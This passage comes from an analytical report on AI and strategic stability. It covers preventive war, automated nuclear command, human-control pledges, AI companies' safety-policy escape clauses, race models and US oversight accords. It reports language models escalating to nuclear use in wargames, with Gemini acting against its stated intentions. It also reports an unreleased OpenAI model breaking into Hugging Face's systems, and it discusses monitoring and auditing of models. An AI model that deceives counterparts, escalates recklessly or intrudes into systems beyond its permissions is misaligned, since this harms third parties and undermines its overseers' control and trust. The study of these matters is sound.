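MAIM assumes that a threatened government will start with the mildest measures and escalate only as far as it must. A government that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer to attack early, while it still can. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

The Cold War record is more reassuring, at least about nuclear programs. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China kept its program. The United States did attack Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

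Suppose a government considering sabotage rates the loss from permanent subordination at 300 and the loss from nuclear war at 1,000. If sabotage is certain to prevent subordination, the government should accept up to a 30% risk of nuclear war. If sabotage has an even chance of working, the limit falls to about 18%, and if it has a 20% chance, to about 8%. These limits are far above the 1% in the earlier example of American surveillance flights near China because the loss from doing nothing is much larger.

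Timing also matters. Suppose an attack carries a 12% risk of nuclear war. The attack is worth that risk while sabotage has an even chance of working, but not once the rival has hardened its data centers and cut the chance to 20%. A government that learns its rival has begun to harden them therefore has a reason to attack now.

This helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, disagree with its critics at RAND. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to stay vulnerable, partly to avoid this kind of panic. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody expects to gain by attacking it. He also wants pledges of restraint. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient, and draws on the steps that steadied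 the nuclear rivalry. Hardening probably makes attack less tempting once it is finished, but the years of construction are dangerous. A government that chose this course would do better to start well before a rival expected it to reach superintelligence.

Preventive war looks more likely for Russia than for China. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. They think the AI race poses this danger even without MAIM, and they expect verification to reduce it. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A clear warning helps if a rival's project alone could provoke a war, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe. But if leaders would otherwise have paid little attention to the project, a doctrine of treating a data center as a threat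 to their survival may create the danger it is supposed to manage.

For now, the danger seems limited. Rendall and colleagues think that political leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over seemingly harmless computing in another nuclear-armed state. They would worry more if a rival's AI were visibly speeding up its own development, or if a crisis had already begun over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In his judgment, neither government seems to think it is approaching strategic defeat.

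Public statements in 2026 have been less calm. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has said whoever wins in AI wins, and that the United States is leading China and everyone else. They see little sign so far that Beijing is set on racing to superintelligence, but warn that such talk could provoke a race. Trump's remarks also give a rival's planners evidence that the American president thinks the winner takes everything, the belief most likely to make a preventive attack look worthwhile.

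Assurances could lower that fear, but Delaney observes that Washington's promises would not bind it once it dominated other countries, since no outside power could then enforce them. One remedy he mentions is to build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to replace them with systems that would. Beijing would have to trust Washington that the systems worked this way, or be allowed to inspect them.

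In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether advanced AI could tempt states into war, to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concluded from RAND's work on the question that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so it is not obvious that experts make the world safer by telling leaders how powerful AI may become. But leaders who do not believe in powerful AI have little reason to regulate AI research at home or negotiate limits abroad.

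## Automated weapons decisions and pledges of human control

A government that threatens a rival with sabotage or a nuclear strike must still decide to carry out the threat, and the rival may expect it to back out. If a machine controls the response and nobody can call it off, the rival has less reason to expect the government to back out.

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine, buried deep underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer linked to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Kahn thought it would score well as a deterrent because it was frightening, automatic and easy to understand. He still rejected it, because a single failure would kill too many people.

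Suppose a country's critical risk is 1%. It stands firm if it thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a foreign leader would really order a nuclear strike, but gives way if it thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine would launch one.

Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance endangers the rival until the rival complies. Kahn's machine, by contrast, would never harm a rival that respected the red line if it worked perfectly. A real machine would sometimes make mistakes, and respecting the red line would not protect the rival from them. If the machine had a 1% chance of launching in error each year, the risk over ten years would be nearly 10%.

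### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a less drastic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its link to the Soviet leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Special missiles could then fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

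People decided whether to turn Perimeter on and, on this account, whether to launch. The system assessed automatically whether an attack had happened and whether the leaders were probably dead. Accounts differ on whether it could also launch without an officer.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, and the American public learned of it only in 1993, when the analyst Bruce Blair described it in *The New York Times*. Because it was secret, the system could not deter an enemy, but it could reassure Soviet leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, told *Wired* in 2009 that it was supposed to restrain hotheads in Moscow. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when they received a doubtful warning.

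Russian officials have since talked about Perimeter more openly. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Trump. The next day Trump said he had responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move. Trump made no concession, but he may have been reacting to Medvedev's tone more than to the system itself.

### Would anyone believe an automated threat?

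Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the first survey, 800 people read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either Putin or a computer would make the final decision.

After the vague warning, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Respondents put the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the computer would decide than when Putin would. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was also higher, at 20% compared with 10.9%.

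The second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third used the same version with 117 members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz found some advantage for automated threats in all three surveys, but the results were not fully consistent. Members of the public, but not the politicians, also expected more accidental launches from an automated system.

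The surveys made the threat easier to believe than it would be in practice, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to find that out for itself. Russia can show its missiles, but it would struggle to prove that it had not kept a way to override the computer.

### What AI changes

Few experts want AI to launch nuclear weapons. AI is more likely to help detect attacks, choose targets, advise commanders and steer drones, where it would influence decisions without making the final one.

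AI systems can act faster than people can follow. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading wiped about $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. The market recovered, but two fleets of armed drones reacting to each other at that speed could sink ships before commanders understood what was happening.

The mistakes of AI systems in nuclear decisions are hard to foresee, partly because nobody has data on real nuclear wars for them to learn from. A Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike, relied on data that its operators had selected to fit their fears. It contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

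On September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came.

A calculation shows why his judgment mattered. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack is one in a million on an ordinary day, about 99% of alarms are false. If the chance rises to one in a hundred during a crisis, about 99% are real. Whoever receives the alarm has to judge which kind of day it is, and a machine that launched on every alarm would not make that judgment.

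Automation can also leave the victim of an attack unsure who, if anyone, ordered it. If a drone rams a patrol boat, the cause could be an order, a software fault or a hacker. A government that wants to frighten its neighbor can exploit this uncertainty by sending the drone and blaming the software.

Other specialists expect AI to make crises calmer. It can sort through far more sensor data than people can, which might reduce false alarms and missed attacks and give leaders more time to think. It could also find weaknesses in a country's own command system before an enemy does. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further in 2019, arguing that new weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need its own automated system to guarantee retaliation.

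The case for a better warning system is strong as long as people keep checking its alarms. Suppose an old system produces ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch 95% of them, so on average half an alarm gets through. If a new system produces one false alarm, but officers trust the system so much that they pass everything on, that one gets through, twice the old average. If they still catch 95%, the average falls to a tenth of what it was. Researchers call the tendency to trust computers too much automation bias, and nobody knows how strong it would be in a nuclear bunker.

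### War games with people

In a 2020 RAND study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues had experts play through a future crisis in East Asia in which the countries had many autonomous weapons. The weapons' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. The study used a single game, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it would.

Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a larger series of games about hacking nuclear command systems, with military officers, officials and academics as players. Many players who could exploit a weakness in the enemy's system did so. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Connecting more software to nuclear command could create more of these weaknesses.

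### War games between language models

Language models can play many more wargames than people can. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models then in use, including GPT-4, run eight invented countries in a simulated conflict. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers changed with the scenario.

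In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other in 21 nuclear crises between two invented superpowers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, and the two did not have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further by accident, and only the side that had acted knew the escalation was accidental.

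| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained until a deadline made defeat certain, then escalated sharply. Both of its all-out wars happened because the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

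Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. It described its unpredictability as an asset but lost eight of its twelve games against the other models. That fits Rovner's doubts about whether threats based on chance bring any leverage.

The game's rules explain part of the violence. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the madman behavior came from the instructions rather than the models. Payne also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

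Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, avoided the problem of game rules by asking for one-off advice. They gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times with the answer options in random order. In escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

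All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A commander who asked such a model the same question twice could therefore get different recommendations. Even with a copy of the model, a rival could not predict its advice, and neither could the government using it. This kind of unpredictability has little use as a threat because the government cannot direct it at anything.

Simulations cannot show what a real commander would do. A language model has no family to lose and has learned from much Cold War writing in which limited nuclear war is an ordinary topic. People in war games know they will go home afterwards, whereas Petrov believed he might be seeing the start of a nuclear war. The studies also tested commercial models that are now older, without the procedures and colleagues that surround a real decision. Even so, the results give armed forces reason to test how an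 AI adviser reacts to deadlines and small changes in wording before relying on it.

### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed with China

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said something similar by August 2026. The exceptions were Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

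Trump and Xi discussed a broader idea at their Shenzhen meeting in November 2026. The next day Bessent called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. According to AsiaOne, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military operations. It reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

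| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, Bessent's account | Shenzhen, Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Use of nuclear weapons | Major military operations | AI in general |
| Human role | Control over the decision | Involvement | Control |
| Status | Both presidents affirmed it | An agreement between the presidents | Something Xi said the countries should do |

Even Bessent's account varied. He also said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would cover far more than major operations.

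Xinhua's summary is short, so the omission does not prove that Xi refused a military pledge. But without an agreed public text, Beijing could later say that it had promised only to cooperate on AI safety, and Washington could say that a particular operation was not major.

### Why nobody can check the pledges

New START's inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, but no inspector can check a decision that a government has not yet made. An inspector might see that a command system requires an officer's approval, but the government could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspector left. Governments are also unlikely to show a rival how their command systems work, since the rival may be able to use that knowledge to disable them.

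The Lima standard is worded loosely enough that Perimeter would arguably have met it, because people switched the system on and an officer made the final decision. That officer would have known only what the system reported, and his superiors would presumably have been dead.

Human involvement can also become a formality. Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had often spent about 20 seconds approving each target that an AI system had marked in Gaza. The Israeli military said that its analysts checked targets independently. A procedure involves a human whether officers catch nine out of ten of a machine's errors or are rushed and catch only one.

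### Why a state that gains from ambiguity can sign

A pledge of human control limits who may make a decision, but a government can still threaten any decision. Russia is one of the seven states that have made this pledge, and it did not weaken Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine, which relied on other people's fear of what he himself might decide. Russia also kept up its launch notifications, and these did not reduce his leverage either.

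Leaders also have a selfish reason to pledge human control. A machine that can start a war takes power away from the president or party leader, and Xi is unlikely to want software deciding that for him. Because rivals cannot verify the pledge, a government that signs it can still keep them uncertain about how much it has automated.

The pledge does make it harder for a government to pass off an attack as an accident. If it has promised that a person takes part in every major military action, it cannot blame software for an attack without admitting that it broke the promise. The victim can ask, perhaps through an incident channel, whether a person took part. Bessent's word "major" weakens this constraint, since a drone that rams a fishing boat may not count.

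The pledge of human control is harder to accept for a state whose threats depend on giving up control. Under a 2022 North Korean law, nuclear forces will strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. This may mean standing orders for officers rather than a machine. Either way, the threat is that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation, and a promise of careful human control could make it less believable.

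### The multilateral talks

Most governments that discuss military AI do not have nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, diplomats mainly discussed autonomous weapons until 2023, when attention to military AI as a whole began to grow. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and a more general one on military AI by 166 to 5. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States and Russia opposed both resolutions, although each country had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

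In February 2026, a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, produced a non-binding statement on human control, command responsibility and risk assessment. BTW Media reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and that the United States and China did not.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons were more ambitious. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Most countries at the November conference supported work toward a treaty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but they settled for two more years of discussion with no commitment to binding rules.

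*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By early Saturday, November 21, the draft referred to negotiating an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and under the final text countries are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, also blames the United States for weakening the text. If he is right, American diplomats were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in the same week that Bessent praised the understanding with Xi.

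The two positions are compatible because a country that keeps a person in charge of its nuclear weapons loses little if its rival doesn't do the same, as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. But on a battlefield, a side whose drones wait for approval may lose to one whose drones act without it. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, calling this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government fears its own restraint will help a less careful enemy.

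That fear can explain American and Russian resistance in Geneva even if neither country wants to stay unpredictable. A treaty with reliable inspections would ease that fear, but inspectors would have to establish whether a drone can attack on its own, which may depend on software its operators can change overnight.

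## AI companies whose safety rules allow for a rival's moves

Many governments at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons feared that their own restraint would help a less careful enemy. AI companies have the same fear about each other, and several have allowed for it in their safety policies. These policies list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and the protections the company would want in place for such a model. An escape clause lets the company loosen its commitment under stated conditions, such as a rival's release of a riskier system.

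A company that says exactly where it will stop lets its rivals plan around that limit. If it keeps its options open, it can surprise them with an early release, which matters most when it is trailing.

### What the five policies commit to

The table compares the policies of five developers, including Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The last three rows describe versions published in 2025.

| Company | What stops or delays a model | Who decides | If a rival is less careful |
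|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | A "Critical" rating halts development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Company leaders, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under four conditions |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Two promises to delay, both of which depend on rivals | A designated safety officer approves models; the board approves policy changes | The promises to delay may not apply |
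| Google DeepMind | Dangerous capabilities without an approved safety case block release | Internal councils | Google may hold back some protections |
| Meta | "Critical" risk stops development; "high" risk stops release | Senior executives | A danger that other models already create may not count |
| xAI | Failing set scores on safety tests | Staff responsible for each risk | The scores stay the same unless xAI revises them |

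OpenAI has the most explicit escape clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Of these conditions, outsiders can easily check only the public announcement.

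Meta's policy has a similar effect without a clause about rivals. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gives the same dangerous help as a rival's may pass. Google wrote that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. xAI set numerical limits, including a rule that its model should lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. That limit doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it is lenient.

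Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed rules about rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make such an argument, it will match their precautions and delay until it has done so.

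Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful a close competitor is, so a secretive rival has the same effect as a reckless one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, and it lists protections it plans to provide whatever others do. But in the situation that worries people most, a close race with a reckless competitor, it leaves itself free to decide.

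### How the commitments loosened

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was stricter. It committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. But it also let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. By October 2024, Anthropic had widened this exception, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

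In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to cover. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from many users getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but the company decided how strict the standard would be just before it had to meet it.

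The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor, and a board member defended no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Critics replied that Anthropic employees had used the same image to assure them the commitment was binding. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

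Later revisions in 2026 tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports. In July the company, which had promised the full reports to all regularly cleared staff, promised them to at least 200 employees instead. It also clarified that a model would not count as highly capable if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace of progress steady.

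Soon after OpenAI published the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to a model with Critical capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

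On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the stronger safeguards it required. OpenAI was therefore deciding what a Critical model needed while it had one to release. However, it accepted new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said it was rewriting the rules because its own models were becoming more capable, so this was not an obvious use of its escape clause.

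### Do escape clauses make things worse?

Critics attacked OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks (Fortune, 2025). They worry that each company can cite the others as a reason to loosen its own safety rules.

Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing a serious accident, so the total risk is about 4.9%. One cuts corners and its risk rises to 3%, and the other four let theirs rise to 2%. Each of the four can say that it added only about one percentage point and is still safer than the riskiest company, but the total risk has more than doubled, to about 10.5%. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk would prevent this only if OpenAI took into account how the others were likely to respond.

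Anthropic defends safety rules that allow for a rival's moves. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow AI development alone.

Suppose a careful company would create a 1% risk if it served the whole market, and a careless one 5%. If they split the market evenly, the total risk is 3%. If the careful company withdraws and all its customers switch to the other, the risk is 5%. If it keeps its half of the market but loosens its rules to keep up, so that its own figure rises to 3%, the total is 4%. That is better than withdrawing but worse than staying in the market with the old precautions.

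The defense of these rules is a strong argument against promising to stop completely, but a weaker reason to drop particular precautions. Much depends on how far each precaution would set the company back. If thorough monitoring takes a fifth more computing, a well-funded company can probably still stay near the front, but it might not after a year's pause. The defense also assumes that the careful company's presence does not speed up everyone else, which critics of Anthropic have long doubted.

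### When a trailing competitor cuts corners

Two formal models of races between rival states give a more detailed account of who takes risks. Their reasoning applies fairly well to companies too.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two players who learn about a dangerous technology over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a player can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version that it understands less. The powerful version gives a player a better chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

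Some invented numbers show the main result. Winning is worth 1, losing to a bitter enemy is worth 0.2, and a disaster is worth 0. A player that wins by cutting corners has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

| Player's position | Chance of winning, careful | Chance of winning, cutting corners | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 2% | 3% | 0.216 | 0.212 |
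| Somewhat behind | 10% | 40% | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Level | 50% | 65% | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Only a player that is somewhat behind cuts corners. A player that is far behind would hardly improve its chances by doing so, and one that is level can win without taking the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the player that cuts corners to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race and knows that cheating is the only way to win.

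The trailing player can get a catch-up gain by making the race less predictable, but it must accept the risk of a disaster that would hurt it as much as the leader. It therefore cuts corners only if losing would be bad enough. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, the player in the middle row would get 0.55 from care and 0.54 from cutting corners, and would stay careful. In the full model, more enmity never makes a race safer.

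Safety research can also raise the risk of a disaster in this model. Suppose the hasty version originally had a 70% chance of causing one. The player in the middle row would then get only 0.24 from cutting corners and would stay careful. If research lowers the chance to 40%, the player cuts corners, and the overall risk rises from zero to 16%. If further research lowers the chance to 10%, the overall risk falls to 4%. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements always help past a certain point, which comes sooner when enmity is high.

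A leading company may also deploy early to stop a reckless rival from deploying first. This reasoning, which resembles Anthropic's for staying at the frontier, shows how a company can speed up a race for the sake of safety.

### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, look at secrecy. In their model each state has a research capability, *x*, and spends an amount *s*, between 0 and 1, on safety. Its performance is what remains, *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1 wins with probability

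e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

and the winner deploys the technology safely with probability *s*. The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2 in performance, a state has about a 60% chance of winning if *m* is 2, and about 98% if *m* is 20.

One study compares states that know nothing about capabilities, states that know only their own, and states that know both their own and their rival's. States that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety because the race is nearly settled, but those that learn they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. Knowing both sides' capabilities is less risky than knowing only one's own, unless the race is highly decisive, in which case it is more dangerous.

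How openness affects AI companies depends on how much they would gain from finishing second. Publishing their progress should calm them if several can do well, but if they believe that the first to automate AI research takes everything, learning that a rival is a month behind could make both companies more reckless. Outsiders see test scores for released models but often not for internal ones, like the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, so companies must partly guess how far along their rivals are.

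Both models leave out much about real companies, which have more than one rival, answer to customers and courts, and employ people who can leave and talk to reporters. Those pressures probably make it harder for a company to take a hidden gamble than for a military program.

### Has competition shortened testing?

In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The *Financial Times* had written that testers now had days instead of months. OpenAI's new framework relied more on automated tests, which can cover more in less time, backed by in-depth reviews. A shorter review is therefore not always weaker, but people given only a few days have less chance to find problems that the automated tests don't cover.

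In 2026, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

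This evidence does not prove that rivals' releases caused the shortcuts, because companies also hurry to please investors or out of confidence among their staff. A good test would compare how long companies spend on testing just after a rival releases a strong model with how long they spend at other times, but companies rarely publish when testing began. Anthropic's statement about its own policy is the clearest evidence, since a company that wanted to look principled had little reason to blame competition.

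Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI took on the cost of the new monitoring, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". It kept seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

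*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor should assess them, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the rest.

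The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The administration then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

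| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying |

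The companies have committed to set up oversight, but they have kept nearly all their freedom to surprise each other. Each company writes its own minimum standards and may set them low. Auditors have no deadline, so a company can hire one in December and release a model in January before the auditor has reported. The published commitments do not require a company to tell its rivals about a coming release, or prevent it from loosening its rules after a rival's release.

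An executive order in June may make the government harder to surprise. It created a voluntary review of up to 30 days, in which companies can give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. But a company in a hurry can skip the review, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the agencies cannot block a release.

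The auditors could still matter, because they could supply the evidence on which conditional promises depend. Anthropic will match its competitors' precautions only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. A competitor's own assurance is unlikely to be enough, but a published report by a credible auditor might be.

Anthropic already asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment publicly within 30 days, and bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. In November OpenAI began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and monitoring from within. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, resolving disputes and publishing findings. Anthropic would have no more reason to delay than it has now if the other signatories kept their auditors' reports secret,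 or if a strong competitor outside the accord, in China for example, published nothing.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act limits quiet changes more firmly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, if they change it materially, to publish the new version with their reasons within 30 days. A company can still loosen its rules the day after a rival's release, and its competitors may not learn why until a month later.

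## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2024–2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other when an AI system causes damage in the other country, along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Neither government has a duty to give such warnings. Both the channel and the dialogue came out of the talks that handle tariffs and minerals.

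### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side, which included several other ministries. According to the two governments' summaries, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and said the United Nations should lead on global rules. The delegations announced no results, and the governments held no second round before Biden left office.

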